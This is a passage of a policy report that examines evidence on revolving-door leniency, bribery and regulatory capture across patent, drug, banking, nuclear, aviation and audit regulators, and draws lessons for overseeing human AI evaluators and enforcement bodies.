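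Part of the explanation is that Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues mostly compared lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed. An official can be rigorous in general and still go easy on one firm.

The patent data show signs of this. Apart from those granted to future or likely employers, patents from examiners who later left received 6–9% more citations than patents from their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe a similar pattern among analysts at private credit-rating agencies. Cornaggia and colleagues (2016) found that analysts gave modestly higher ratings to companies they later joined. Kempf (2015) found about the same bias in another group of analysts, although they were more accurate overall than their peers.

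The future employer's interests also differ. A patent law firm gains when an examiner grants its clients' applications. The patent office's letters to applicants name the law firm and often omit the inventor's company, so the examiner is in effect judging the firm. A firm that defends companies against the SEC is not itself accused of anything, and it gets more clients when enforcement is aggressive.

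Patent examiners also have more discretion over each case than SEC lawyers do. One examiner makes the decision, and a busy supervisor approves nearly everything. An SEC lawyer in a civil case works in front of a court and opposing lawyers, who would notice an unusually weak case. The SEC lawyer's effort is also more visible, because a large penalty or a charge against a chief executive is public and the lawyer can point to it in a job interview. A patent applicant's law firm may see an examiner's well-reasoned rejection as an obstacle.

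Neither study shows how much each of these differences matters, but *The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang, 2023) found both patterns inside a single agency. Yang traced 724 FDA reviewers who worked on 1,121 new drug applications between 2009 and 2019. About a fifth of them later joined drug companies that had submitted applications. Supervisors have more say over approval, and the drugs approved by those who later left went on to have more reports of harmful side effects. Junior staff who later left spent longer on their reviews than those who stayed.

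Yang's measures are indirect, since many side effects go unreported and a long review may be slow rather than thorough. Yang also found no evidence that future leavers were more likely to approve an application directly. But the split fits the idea that officials offer employers leniency if they control the decision and hard work if they don't. Seniority alone can't explain the split, because the patent examiners who leave are mostly junior.

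An AI evaluator's position is closer to the patent examiner's. The developer being tested is often the evaluator's likely future employer, the evaluator has wide discretion over how hard to push a model, and outsiders may never see the result. Demonstrating skill could still help the evaluator get hired, however, because the developer does see the result. If an enforcement body had colleagues check each evaluator's choices, it would be harder for an evaluator to be lenient.

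### Banks with two supervisors

Researchers can also measure leniency by comparing how two agencies judge the same company. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting many American banks, with 12 or 18 months between visits. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in a journal in 2014) compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave between 1996 and 2010. Because the schedule fixes the turns in advance, neither side should systematically visit a bank in its worse years.

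Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. If federal and state examiners had been equally strict, each group would have made about half of the downgrades. State examiners raised ratings more often, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners probably rely most on judgment. States whose examiners were more lenient also had more bank failures.

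Agarwal and colleagues found that concern for the local economy explained more of the gap than anything else they tested. A rise of one standard deviation in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap by about 50%. State examiners were also more lenient where they had less experience or where the state spent less of its budget on training. A regulator can therefore be lenient without the prospect of a job in industry, because it wants to protect the local economy or lacks expertise. Both reasons could apply to a government that hopes its AI companies will lead the world and can't afford to hire many people who understand their models.

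The study found no support for the idea that the revolving door made states lenient. States where more examiners moved into private finance were stricter. This finding is the weakest part of the study, because the same count of job moves, taken from CVs on a networking website, was used to measure both the pull of industry jobs and the quality of the examiners. If skilled examiners are both stricter and more employable, a state's average could hide individual examiners who favoured particular banks.

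Banks also seemed to adjust their accounts before federal examinations, much as Zou found cleaner air on days when people knew pollution monitors would be running. If this improved their federal ratings, the true difference in strictness is larger than the measured one.

The same comparison would be useful in AI even with too few tests for statistical analysis. If the American and British institutes separately tested the same model and one kept giving milder verdicts, someone could ask why, though the gap alone would not show which institute was right.

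### A supervisor's career as a share option

Career hopes might also make a supervisor tolerate too much risk. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, a working paper from October 2026, treats the chance of a later job as something like a share option. A supervisor may join the bank if the job is attractive but can stay in public service if it isn't. If the bank is worth V, the job is worth a share α of that value, and the supervisor gives up K by leaving, then the chance to move is worth

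max(αV − K, 0).

Suppose the bank is worth $10 billion, the job is worth 0.01% of that, or $1 million, and the supervisor would give up $800,000 by taking it, so moving is worth $200,000. Then suppose the bank takes a gamble that will leave it worth either $14 billion or $6 billion, with equal probability. The bank's average value hasn't changed, but the supervisor gains $600,000 by moving if the gamble succeeds and stays put if it fails, so the chance to move is now worth $300,000 on average. The supervisor therefore has a reason to let the bank gamble, although the public may have to pay if it loses.

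Charles-Cadogan presents a theory with illustrative numbers and does not claim to have measured an effect. The paper uses the failures of Lehman Brothers, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank to illustrate how weak supervision can let risks build up, not to prove that career hopes caused the failures. The example assumes that a supervisor loses nothing when a bank collapses, although in practice a scandal could ruin their prospects everywhere. The theory may apply to AI developers that pay staff partly in shares, because an evaluator who expected a job at one would stand to gain from a risky launch that might make the company far more valuable.

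### Do cooling-off periods work?

A cooling-off period mainly limits what former officials can do for a new employer, and companies do seem to gain from hiring them. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6%, relative to their industry, on the day they announced hiring a former regulator. Investors may have expected expertise, favours or both. According to Charles-Cadogan's summary of *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025), companies became more likely to win government contracts after appointing recent former regulators, and the price of some contracts later rose through renegotiation. This result is harder to explain by expertise alone.

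It is harder to find out whether the restrictions also change the decisions officials make while still in office. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses a pay threshold in American law to study this. One set of restrictions, including a one-year ban on lobbying one's former agency, applies only to officials whose basic pay reaches the threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Officials who want to avoid these restrictions can keep their pay just below it.

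Using payroll records for 22 million federal employees, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found unusual clusters of employees just under the threshold at 33 agencies. They estimate that 49% of regulators at these agencies respond to the incentive, giving up an average of $6,400 in pay. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013 and a cluster appeared there only afterwards, which is good evidence that the threshold causes the clustering. Officials in the clusters were also more likely to leave government later and, if they left, to go into lobbying.

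Once the rule applied to the SEC, lawyers above the threshold increased their enforcement activity. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that the prospect of industry jobs had been making them lenient. This is compatible with the seemingly conflicting finding by deHaan and colleagues, because they measured how aggressively lawyers pursued cases after the SEC had filed charges. A count of enforcement actions also depends on whether lawyers bring cases at all. Lawyers who hope for industry jobs may bring fewer cases but pursue them more aggressively.

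Some of the increase in the SEC comparison, however, could come from a change in which lawyers were above the pay threshold. If those who most wanted industry jobs kept their pay below it, the lawyers left above it may already have been more committed to enforcement.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also built a model to estimate what would happen if the government changed the restrictions. Their 2023 draft and a summary of the research, Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, give somewhat different figures.

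| Change to the restrictions | Source | Effect on leniency | Effect on the supply of staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extend from one year to two | 2023 draft | 0.5% lower | 0.13% lower |
| Abolish | 2023 draft | 1.7% higher | 0.2% higher |
| Abolish | Drexel LeBow | Almost 3% higher | 0.07% higher |

The rule's benefits and drawbacks are both small, largely because officials can avoid it by staying under the threshold. Congressional staff did the same after a 2007 law restricted lobbying by higher-paid staff. According to PoliSciData, staff moved disproportionately into jobs that paid less than the cutoff, and those who did were more likely than similar colleagues to become lobbyists. Other evidence is mixed. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite one study that found restrictions had little effect on public utility commissioners, and another that found a significant effect on congressional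 staff.

These figures are weak evidence about the effects of a longer ban that covered everyone regardless of pay. Such a ban would be harder to avoid, so it would probably reduce leniency more but also discourage more applicants. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against treating their results as a case for such bans, because the hope of a later job may attract talented people and make them work harder. Yang found that drug companies that hired junior FDA reviewers later produced drugs with fewer reported side effects, a benefit that a ban would prevent.

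The effect on recruitment could be much larger in AI. A fall of 0.13% means 13 fewer people in a workforce of 10,000, and AI developers don't compete for most federal workers. In the EU's small evaluation unit, losing two or three specialists could leave nobody able to test for a particular danger. Paying people for the time they can't work in the industry would reduce this problem, but none of these studies measured the effect of a paid cooling-off period.

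### Signs of bribery in test records

Bribes seldom leave a public trace, as job moves usually do, but economists can sometimes find the falsified results that a bribe paid for. *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva 2015) did this with emissions tests on cars in Mexico City. A technician who took a bribe could test a clean car and record the results as those of a dirty one. If the technician used the same clean car several times in a row, consecutive cars in the records had suspiciously similar readings.

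Oliva measured how much more alike neighbouring readings were than expected by chance, and from this estimated that at least 9.6% of owners of old cars paid bribes, typically of around $20. The estimate assumes that honest tests don't produce the same similarity, so a badly adjusted machine could distort it. It also misses bribes that leave no run of similar readings, such as a payment to enter an invented number, so the true share may be higher.

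An AI enforcement body could look for similar patterns. If an evaluator secretly tested an older, safer model in place of the new one, the recorded answers might match the older model's too closely. Like repeat checks, this comparison would miss a half-hearted test of the right model.

Competition between inspectors can encourage leniency even if no one pays a bribe. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state capped test fees, so garages had little room to compete on price, and an easy pass was one of the few other things they could offer.

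The weakest assumption is that cars and their owners were otherwise similar in places with many garages and places with few. A busy district might have newer cars, for example, which would pass more often anyway. This is less worrying because garages lost customers after failing their cars, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

The result is directly relevant to proposals to license several private auditors of AI. Having more auditors would normally lower prices and add expertise, but if developers can choose their auditors, it would also give each developer more chances to find a lenient one. Assigning auditors at random, which worked in Gujarat, would keep the extra auditors without letting developers choose among them.

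### Influence that leaves no trace in the data

Researchers can study only the career moves they can find. Tabakovic and Wollmann relied on lists of people licensed to practise before the patent office, so they would have missed an examiner who joined a company in another role. Bien and Prasad used LinkedIn and other public sources, which may not show private consulting. *Rethinking revolving door research* points out that press coverage tends to focus on famous officials, although ordinary civil servants make more of the moves.

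Inspectors who hope for a job but never get one are a bigger problem. Suppose 40 of 100 inspectors go easy on companies in the hope of a job, and companies hire ten of them. A study that compares those ten with the 90 who stayed would include the other 30 lenient inspectors in its baseline for normal strictness. It would attribute the leniency of at most ten people to the revolving door, when the hope of a job had influenced 40. Tabakovic and Wollmann partly avoid this by looking at nearby firms that might have hired an examiner, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues partly avoid it by studying officials still in government.

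Officials can also do some of the most valuable favours before there is a decision to record, by leaving a company off the list of targets, writing a weak rule or advising a minister to wait. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, did not dispute the findings on SEC lawyers but told The New York Times that no single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency. An AI enforcement body could make such favours easier to detect by recording who decided not to open an investigation and why. Colleagues could then review the file if that person later joined the developer.

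Companies can also reward people who never change jobs. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 66 of 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on drug approvals received payments from drug companies, and describes this as a "pay-later conflict". The payments alone don't prove that the advice was biased. But the European Commission's check on an outside expert's recent contracts can't reveal a payment made a year after the expert's report.

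## Cases of bribed or captured inspectors

Court records and official inquiries can fill some of the gaps in the statistics, because they often show what an insider received, what they did in return and how someone found out. Four of the seven cases below involve bribes, one of which the inspector refused. The other three involve regulators that investigators or critics considered too close to an industry.

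### Drug reviewers at the FDA

A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a generic drug, a copy of a medicine whose patent has expired. In the 1980s, a small group of chemists in the agency's Division of Generic Drugs reviewed the applications. The first company to get approval could sell its copy for a while before its rivals could.

Charles Chang, who supervised some of the chemists, took more than $78,000 in illegal payments from several companies, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter. Prosecutors' documents listed furniture, a computer and a free trip to Hong Kong. Others took far less, and the conviction of Walter Kletch, a review chemist, rested on two $500 gift certificates, according to FDA's *Walter S. Kletch; Denial of Hearing; Final Debarment Order* (1994).

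Companies mainly stood to gain a better place in the review queue. Pink Sheet's *Former FDAer Chang Says Favoritism Was "Common" in Generic Drug Division* describes a sworn statement Chang gave Congress in May 1989. He said that staff took applications out of turn, sent some to fast reviewers and others to "picky" ones, or left them in a desk drawer. Chang claimed he had been helping small companies compete with larger ones that had friends in the division. He had an obvious reason to make his motives look good, but a government investigator confirmed that the division had no internal procedures for reviewing applications.

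It is much less clear which approvals the payments changed. Staff shredded their working papers after approving a drug and didn't have to record meetings with companies, so investigators struggled to check whether some companies had faced tougher demands than others. Ashok Patel, an executive at Par Pharmaceuticals, paid a supervisor about $4,500, and the judge who sentenced him saw no evidence of a favour in return. FDA's *Ashok Patel; Denial of Hearing and Final Debarment Order* (1994) reports that the judge compared the money to insurance, because it bought a friend who wouldn't hide Par's applications. Patel was still guilty, since American law forbids giving an official a gratuity for an official act even if the two sides never agree on an exchange. An AI evaluator could similarly accept a series of small presents without promising to soften a test.

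One official, Jan Sturm, sold information instead, agreeing to show the president of American Therapeutics, a generic drug company, files on 25 brand-name drugs that were coming off patent. The president promised $10,000 at once and at least $30,000 more if the files were useful, then said they weren't and paid only the $10,000.

In 1990 a jury convicted the division's director, Marvin Seife, of perjury for statements he had made to investigators about meals with company executives. One executive testified that he had raised a delayed application at a lunch in 1987, and the approval came 13 days later. He also said he had offered $150,000 to $200,000 to lobby Congress for a plan that would have raised the division's status. The executive testified under a plea agreement, Seife called the plan "goofy", and the timing doesn't prove that the lunch led to the approval. But an AI enforcement body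 short of money might find it hard to be strict with a developer that was lobbying to increase the body's budget.

Mylan, a competing generic drug company, exposed the scheme. It thought the division was treating it unfairly and hired private detectives, who obtained photographs and documents suggesting that Chang was receiving expensive gifts. Mylan took the evidence to a congressional subcommittee in June 1988.

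In October 1990, American Therapeutics was fined $1 million for paying officials in connection with its application to sell the antibiotic erythromycin. According to Pink Sheet's *Former Generic Industry Exec Who Went Undercover For DOJ No Longer Debarred*, prosecutors later charged one of the company's former vice-presidents with helping to file false information in the same application. Early in the investigation, a congressman had stressed that nobody had found an unsafe or ineffective drug among the division's approvals, but these events made that less reassuring.

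Chang received a year of work release, three years of probation, 1,000 hours of community service and a $10,000 fine. The president of American Therapeutics, who had given four officials more than $60,000, received two years in prison. Congress passed the Generic Drug Enforcement Act in 1992, and the FDA used it to permanently ban Kletch and Patel from working for any company with a drug application. Chang suggested assigning reviewers by lottery, much as the Gujarat experiment later assigned auditors.

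### The head of China's internet regulator

From 2013 to 2016, Lu Wei ran the Cyberspace Administration of China, which now also enforces the country's rules on generative AI. In March 2019 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for taking 32 million yuan (about $4.6 million) in bribes (Shen, 2019, *Former Deputy Publicity Minister Jailed for 14 Years for Bribery*). According to The Japan Times' *China's former top internet regulator sentenced 14 years prison* (2019), the money came from companies and individuals who wanted help with regulatory issues or with promoting their businesses online.

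Only part of this money can have concerned internet regulation, because Lu took bribes between 2002 and 2017, in almost every post he held, according to South China Morning Post's *China's former internet tsar Lu Wei jailed for 14 years for bribery*. Press accounts of the judgment describe the favours in general terms, so they don't show which regulatory decisions changed.

The Communist Party's corruption watchdog began investigating Lu in November 2017, according to Caixin Global's *Former Internet Czar Admits to Corruption* (2018). He pleaded guilty at a one-day trial. The party had also accused him of disloyalty, and the China Media Project, a research group, wrote that the real reasons for his fall remained unclear. The conviction is reasonable evidence that companies bribed an official at this level, but only weak evidence that the watchdog would have caught an equally corrupt regulator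 who had kept the leadership's favour. The reported response was to punish Lu and confiscate the proceeds, with no reported change in how the agency dealt with companies.

### Athletics officials who hid doping cases

The private federation that governs world athletics, then called the IAAF, enforced the sport's anti-doping rules while seeking sponsorship from the countries whose athletes it policed. In September 2020 a Paris court convicted Lamine Diack, its president from 1999 to 2015, of corruption. According to The Moscow Times' *Former Athletics Chief Guilty of Russian Doping Corruption* (2024), the scheme covered up the cases of 23 Russian athletes.

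Athletes suspected of doping paid about €3.2 million for what the conspirators called "full protection", according to Euronews' *Former athletics chief Lamine Diack jailed over corruption and breach of trust* (2020). Dawn reported that Diack solicited €3.45 million. In return for the payments, officials concealed test results, so athletes who should have been serving bans could keep competing, including at the 2012 Olympics.

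Diack gave a second motive, saying he was protecting the federation's finances while it negotiated sponsorship contracts with a Russian bank and a Russian broadcaster. The court also found that he had slowed anti-doping procedures in exchange for Russian funding of a presidential campaign in Senegal, which he denied. An AI auditor that depends on a few large clients could face the same financial pressure even if no one offers its staff a bribe.

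The conspirators included Gabriel Dollé, the federation's head of anti-doping, who received a two-year suspended sentence and a €140,000 fine. Dollé and the president were both involved, so requiring both to approve a decision would have added no protection, as in the earlier example of a corrupt manager who suppresses every report.

The scheme collapsed partly because Liliya Shobukhova, a Russian marathon runner who had paid to hide her doping and been banned anyway, testified to investigators about the payments. When a bribe fails, the person who paid it has a grievance and no legal way to get the money back. The German broadcaster ARD had made the allegations public in December 2014.

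The court sentenced Diack to four years in prison, two of them suspended, and fined him €500,000, but acquitted him of money laundering. He appealed, which kept him out of jail, and died the following year before a court heard the appeal. In 2017 the federation had moved anti-doping work to a new Athletics Integrity Unit, which operates separately from the federation's leadership.

### An offer to a weapons inspector

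Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, led the UN's search for banned weapons in Iraq from 1991 to 1997. In 2005 he told Reuters that Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, had said that "a couple of million" dollars was available if the inspectors reported the right things. Ekéus said he refused. Outside the Beltway's *Saddam Tried to Bribe WMD Inspectors* reproduces a newspaper account of the interview.

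A clean report could have led the Security Council to lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports. Ekéus estimated that those exports had earned Iraq at least $15 billion a year before the war, or about $2 million every 70 minutes.

The claim rests mainly on Ekéus's word, and the sum is uncertain, since the journalist Christopher Hitchens remembered him giving it as $1.5 million. Aziz denied making the offer. The UN's inquiry into corruption in its Iraqi oil-for-food programme heard both men and was inclined to doubt Aziz. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), Aziz had made other false statements. He was also facing criminal charges in Iraq, so an admission could have hurt him.

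Iraq's other conduct makes Ekéus's account more believable. The inquiry found that Iraq planned in 1995 to bribe Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then the UN Secretary-General, with $13.5 million or $15 million in instalments. Iraq paid well over $1 million to go-betweens, but the inquiry found no evidence that Boutros-Ghali received any of it or knew about the payments. A go-between can collect a bribe meant for an official who never hears of it, so proof that a company paid to influence an AI evaluator wouldn't show that the evaluator was corrupt. The inquiry's later *Report on Programme Manipulation* also covers the bribery of an inspector from Saybolt, a private company that checked Iraqi oil shipments.

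Ekéus's refusal left the inspections unchanged, and the public learned of the offer only about eight years after he left the job. An enforcement body should hear about such an offer within days, because a briber who fails with one inspector can try another.

### Gifts to offshore oil inspectors

The US Minerals Management Service collected payments from offshore oil companies and also inspected their platforms. In May 2010, five weeks after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, the Interior Department's inspector general published an investigation of the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. An anonymous letter had prompted the investigation in 2008.

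Investigators found that inspectors had accepted hunting and fishing trips, meals and sports tickets from companies. One inspector examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there, which he later took.

It is less certain that any of this made inspections more lenient. A source alleged that some inspectors let company staff fill in the inspection forms in pencil and then went over the answers in ink. Investigators searched 556 files and found a few with both pencil and ink, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had falsified them. The case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires evidence that decisions moved toward the industry's interest.

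The case fits Kwak's idea of cultural capture. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," the district manager told investigators. Most of the inspectors had worked on the same platforms, and many had grown up, hunted and fished with the people they inspected.

A different office had inspected the Deepwater Horizon, although the timing of the report encouraged people to connect the gifts with the explosion. Most of the gifts also dated from before 2007, when the agency dismissed a supervisor for accepting one. A presidential commission put more weight on the agency's lack of money and expertise, and on the government's interest in oil revenue. The agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. By October 2011 the government had split the agency into three, so that the officials who enforced safety no longer worked for the agency that collected the revenue.

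### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

After the March 2011 tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and academic. The commission could legally demand documents, and it interviewed more than 1,000 people. In July 2012 it called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

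The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and utilities had long hired the ministry's retired officials. But the commission's most striking evidence concerned decisions rather than jobs or money.

In the early 1990s a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power. It decided they did not need to, then asked the companies to write the justification. A long loss of power caused the 2011 meltdowns. The accident inquiry also found that by 2006 both the agency and TEPCO knew a large enough tsunami could cut off power at the plant, yet the agency never ordered TEPCO to protect it.

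The agency had depended on TEPCO in an earlier case. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected equipment at the plant, told Japanese regulators about a cracked part that he believed TEPCO was hiding. According to The New York Times, the regulators gave his name to TEPCO and told the company to inspect its own reactors.

Of the three capture cases, this one comes closest to passing Carpenter and Moss's test, because the commission identified particular decisions, the industry's part in them and the resulting harm. But the commission also found that the regulators lacked expertise, so they may sometimes have accepted the companies' arguments because they couldn't assess them. Hindsight also makes a tsunami warning look much clearer than it did among all the other warnings an agency receives.

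In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the industry ministry.

### Boeing employees certifying the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets authorised employees of aircraft makers do much of the work of certifying their employers' aircraft. These employees act on the FAA's behalf, but their employers pay them and decide on their promotions.

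Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but some of the FAA engineers responsible for certification didn't know this. The FAA had also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

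A US House committee reported in 2020 that some of Boeing's authorised employees had known about safety concerns and not told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing also had a financial reason to make the software look unimportant, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the new model.

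The rival explanation is that the FAA was too weak to do its job. Hadfield and Clark call its oversight "grossly underfunded and inadequate" and note that government inspectors had repeatedly warned of this before the crashes. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 authorised Boeing employees. With so few staff, even an agency with no sympathy for Boeing might have missed the problem. Two Boeing pilots also misled the FAA about the software, as the company admitted in 2021. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary nevertheless concluded in 2020 that the system of delegation was sound.

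A shortage of money and expertise can't explain everything the House committee found. FAA specialists wanted better protection for the aircraft's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but FAA managers overruled them after Boeing objected. This suggests that the FAA sometimes deferred to Boeing, but it is weaker evidence that deference caused the crashes, because the rudder cables played no part in them. Understaffing and deception seem to explain more of the failure to catch MCAS than deference does.

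More money would help an AI enforcement body whose staff can't keep up with developers, but it would do little for one whose managers overrule the staff. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee authorised to act on the agency's behalf, and made it illegal for companies to interfere with those employees' work.

### Rank, price and discovery

| Case | Insiders | What they received | What was at stake | How it came to light |
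| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic drugs | Reviewers and a supervisor | From $1,000 to over $78,000 each | Earlier sales of a new generic | A competitor's detectives |
| Lu Wei | Head of the regulator | $4.6 million over about 15 years | Not public | Party investigators |
| Athletics | President and head of anti-doping | About €3.2 million across the scheme | Athletes' careers and sponsorship | An athlete who had paid, and journalists |
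| Iraq | Chief inspector | About $2 million, refused | Oil exports of at least $15 billion a year | Ekéus himself |
| Offshore oil | Field inspectors | Trips, tickets and a job | Repairs, fines and lost production | An anonymous letter |
| Fukushima | Senior regulators | No known bribe | Costly safety work and shutdowns | An inquiry after the accident |
| 737 MAX | Boeing staff and FAA managers | No known bribe | $1 million per aircraft for one airline | Inquiries after two crashes |

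In cases where the bribe and the stakes are both known, the bribe is tiny by comparison, as the economic models predict. By the earlier formula, an official with $300,000 to lose (an invented figure) would accept a $78,000 bribe if they thought the chance of discovery was below about one in five.

Higher-ranking insiders generally received or were offered more, although these cases come from different countries and decades. They could also do more in return. A drug reviewer could delay or speed up an application, whereas the head of a federation could suppress a case even after the testers did their work correctly. Protecting AI evaluators from bribery would not help if a corrupt director could withhold an accurate report. A director also has fewer colleagues who could notice the corruption.

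As far as the public accounts show, all seven cases came to light through outsiders, participants or accidents, not through the body's own routine checks. Mylan could suspect favouritism because it could compare its delays with its competitors' approvals. An AI developer has much less to compare when the testing framework is secret and the government doesn't publish the results. Even a public record of when each test began and ended would give rivals a chance to notice unequal treatment.

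### Why cases can't show how common corruption is

These cases all became public, so they exclude bribes that nobody discovered and most of the offers that inspectors refused. Ten convictions could come from 20 corrupt inspectors who each had a 50% chance of exposure, or from 1,000 who each had a 1% chance.

Even a high rate inside one office is hard to interpret. By July 1989, investigators had implicated seven of the 30 chemists and consumer officers (23%) in the FDA's generic drug division, according to Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Probe Includes Two More FDAers Being Investigated by US Attorney*. But investigators chose the division because they already had evidence against it. The figure may also be too low for the division, since they would have missed gifts that left no trace.

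Discovered cases are also unlikely to be typical, because inspectors who take bribes often are more likely to be caught. Suppose that among 100 corrupt inspectors, 20 take 20 bribes each and 80 take only one, and that each bribe has a 5% chance of exposure. Investigators will catch about 13 of the frequent bribe-takers (a 64% chance each) and four of the others, so frequent bribe-takers will make up about three-quarters of the known cases. Chang, who took furniture and a trip to Hong Kong, may therefore be a poor guide to an evaluator who once accepts a promise of a job.

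Competitors and disgruntled bribe-payers appear in the known cases partly because schemes without them are more likely to stay hidden. Countries with free courts, active journalists and powerful legislatures also produce more documented cases, which doesn't mean that their inspectors are more corrupt.

Known cases of regulatory capture are skewed toward industries that have had disasters, because governments rarely hold a full inquiry into a regulator otherwise. If half of all regulators were too close to their industries, and closeness had no effect on safety, about half of the inquiries held after disasters would still find a regulator that was too close. To show that closeness causes disasters, researchers would need to examine regulators in similar industries that had avoided disasters.

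An AI enforcement body could get a less distorted estimate of how many of its staff would accept a bribe by testing them at random, for example with undercover offers, because it would know how many people it had tested as well as how many had failed. In a unit of 36 people, however, the test would not be conclusive even if nobody failed. If one in 20 would accept a bribe and the body tested ten at random, it would probably find none who would.

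## Cases in which monitoring plans or methods leaked

The corrupt insiders in the bribery cases mostly sold decisions. An insider can also help the inspected party by revealing where or how inspectors will look. The best-documented example comes from auditing, where the firm that received the leaked information later admitted the facts. The arms-control cases are less clear, because much of the evidence comes from spies, defectors and governments with an interest in which account is believed.

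### KPMG and its regulator's secret lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of accounting firms' audits of companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and the SEC oversees it. Its inspectors read the workpapers, the files in which auditors record what they checked. The board reveals which audits it has chosen only shortly before an inspection, so that a firm can't do extra work on them or alter the files (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud*).

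KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, was doing badly in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts KPMG admitted. In 2015 the firm hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on the team inspecting KPMG. His pay rose from about $240,000 to $525,000, according to POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*.

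Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive before he left. They included the list of KPMG audits the board planned to inspect in 2015, the criteria it used to choose them, and the focus of each inspection.

Sweet later testified that his new colleagues began asking about the board's plans over lunch on his first day. The next day, he said, David Middendorf, who was in charge of audit quality, told him to remember where his paycheck came from. Middendorf testified that he had asked Sweet to share only what he was allowed to. But emails show that Thomas Whittle soon asked for the list and forwarded it to Middendorf, his boss, with the comment "Obviously, very sensitive."

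KPMG had already locked the workpapers for all but two of the audits on the 2015 list, and it doesn't seem to have altered any. But Sweet told some audit partners why the board had picked their audits, so that they could prepare better answers. He passed the selection criteria to a consultant whom KPMG had hired to predict the next year's inspections. He also sent a colleague the board's confidential criticisms of another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG win business from a different Spanish bank. An evaluator who had tested several developers' models could likewise use confidential findings about them to help a new employer compete.

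Further leaks came from PCAOB staff who wanted to follow Sweet to KPMG. Cynthia Holder, a friend who still inspected KPMG audits, emailed him a confidential document while he was pressing the firm to hire her. According to Sweet, she also asked him whether to write up a possible problem in a KPMG audit and agreed not to when he advised against it. She joined KPMG in August 2015.

Jeffrey Wada, another inspector, was angry that the board had passed him over for promotion in March 2016. Later that month he called Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the board planned to inspect. Wada was inspecting a different accounting firm, but Sweet testified that Wada had found the names by opening the KPMG team's schedule in the board's database. The board could have prevented this leak by restricting inspectors to the files for their own cases. That restriction wouldn't have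 stopped leaks by Sweet or Holder, who needed the KPMG files to do their jobs.

### How KPMG used the 2016 list

KPMG had already issued its audit reports when it received Wada's list, but it could still change the files. Professional standards gave auditors 45 days after issuing a report to assemble the final workpapers.

Middendorf, Whittle and David Britt, a banking partner, arranged for Sweet and others to review the workpapers for seven banks on the list. All seven were in an internal programme that monitored how KPMG audited loan-loss allowances, the money a bank sets aside for loans it may not recover. To hide the purpose, Britt told the audit teams that the firm needed information on all 35 banks in the programme. The reviewers suggested changes, and each audit team decided which to make.

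That year's inspections produced no criticism of KPMG's work on general loan-loss allowances, an area where it had often done badly. The board rated two of the reviewed audits so good that it wanted to find out why, and KPMG credited its own quality controls. After the leak came to light, the board inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found faults in the loan-loss work in six of them.

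The difference is strong evidence that the first inspections had given the board too favourable a picture. It is a poor measure of the altered files' effect, because the replacement banks may have been harder to audit and the inspectors now knew that KPMG had cheated.

Some of the changes may have made the audits better. Sweet testified that one review found such serious problems that KPMG changed its conclusion about the client. But the leak made the inspections less informative about all the other audits. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, of which 400 are faulty, and the board will inspect 50, of which 20 are faulty. If the firm gets the list and repairs those 20, the board will find no faulty audits, even though 380 remain.

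The success also gave KPMG a reason to seek another leak. Whittle worried that without the next year's list, the deficiencies would return and the firm would struggle to explain them.

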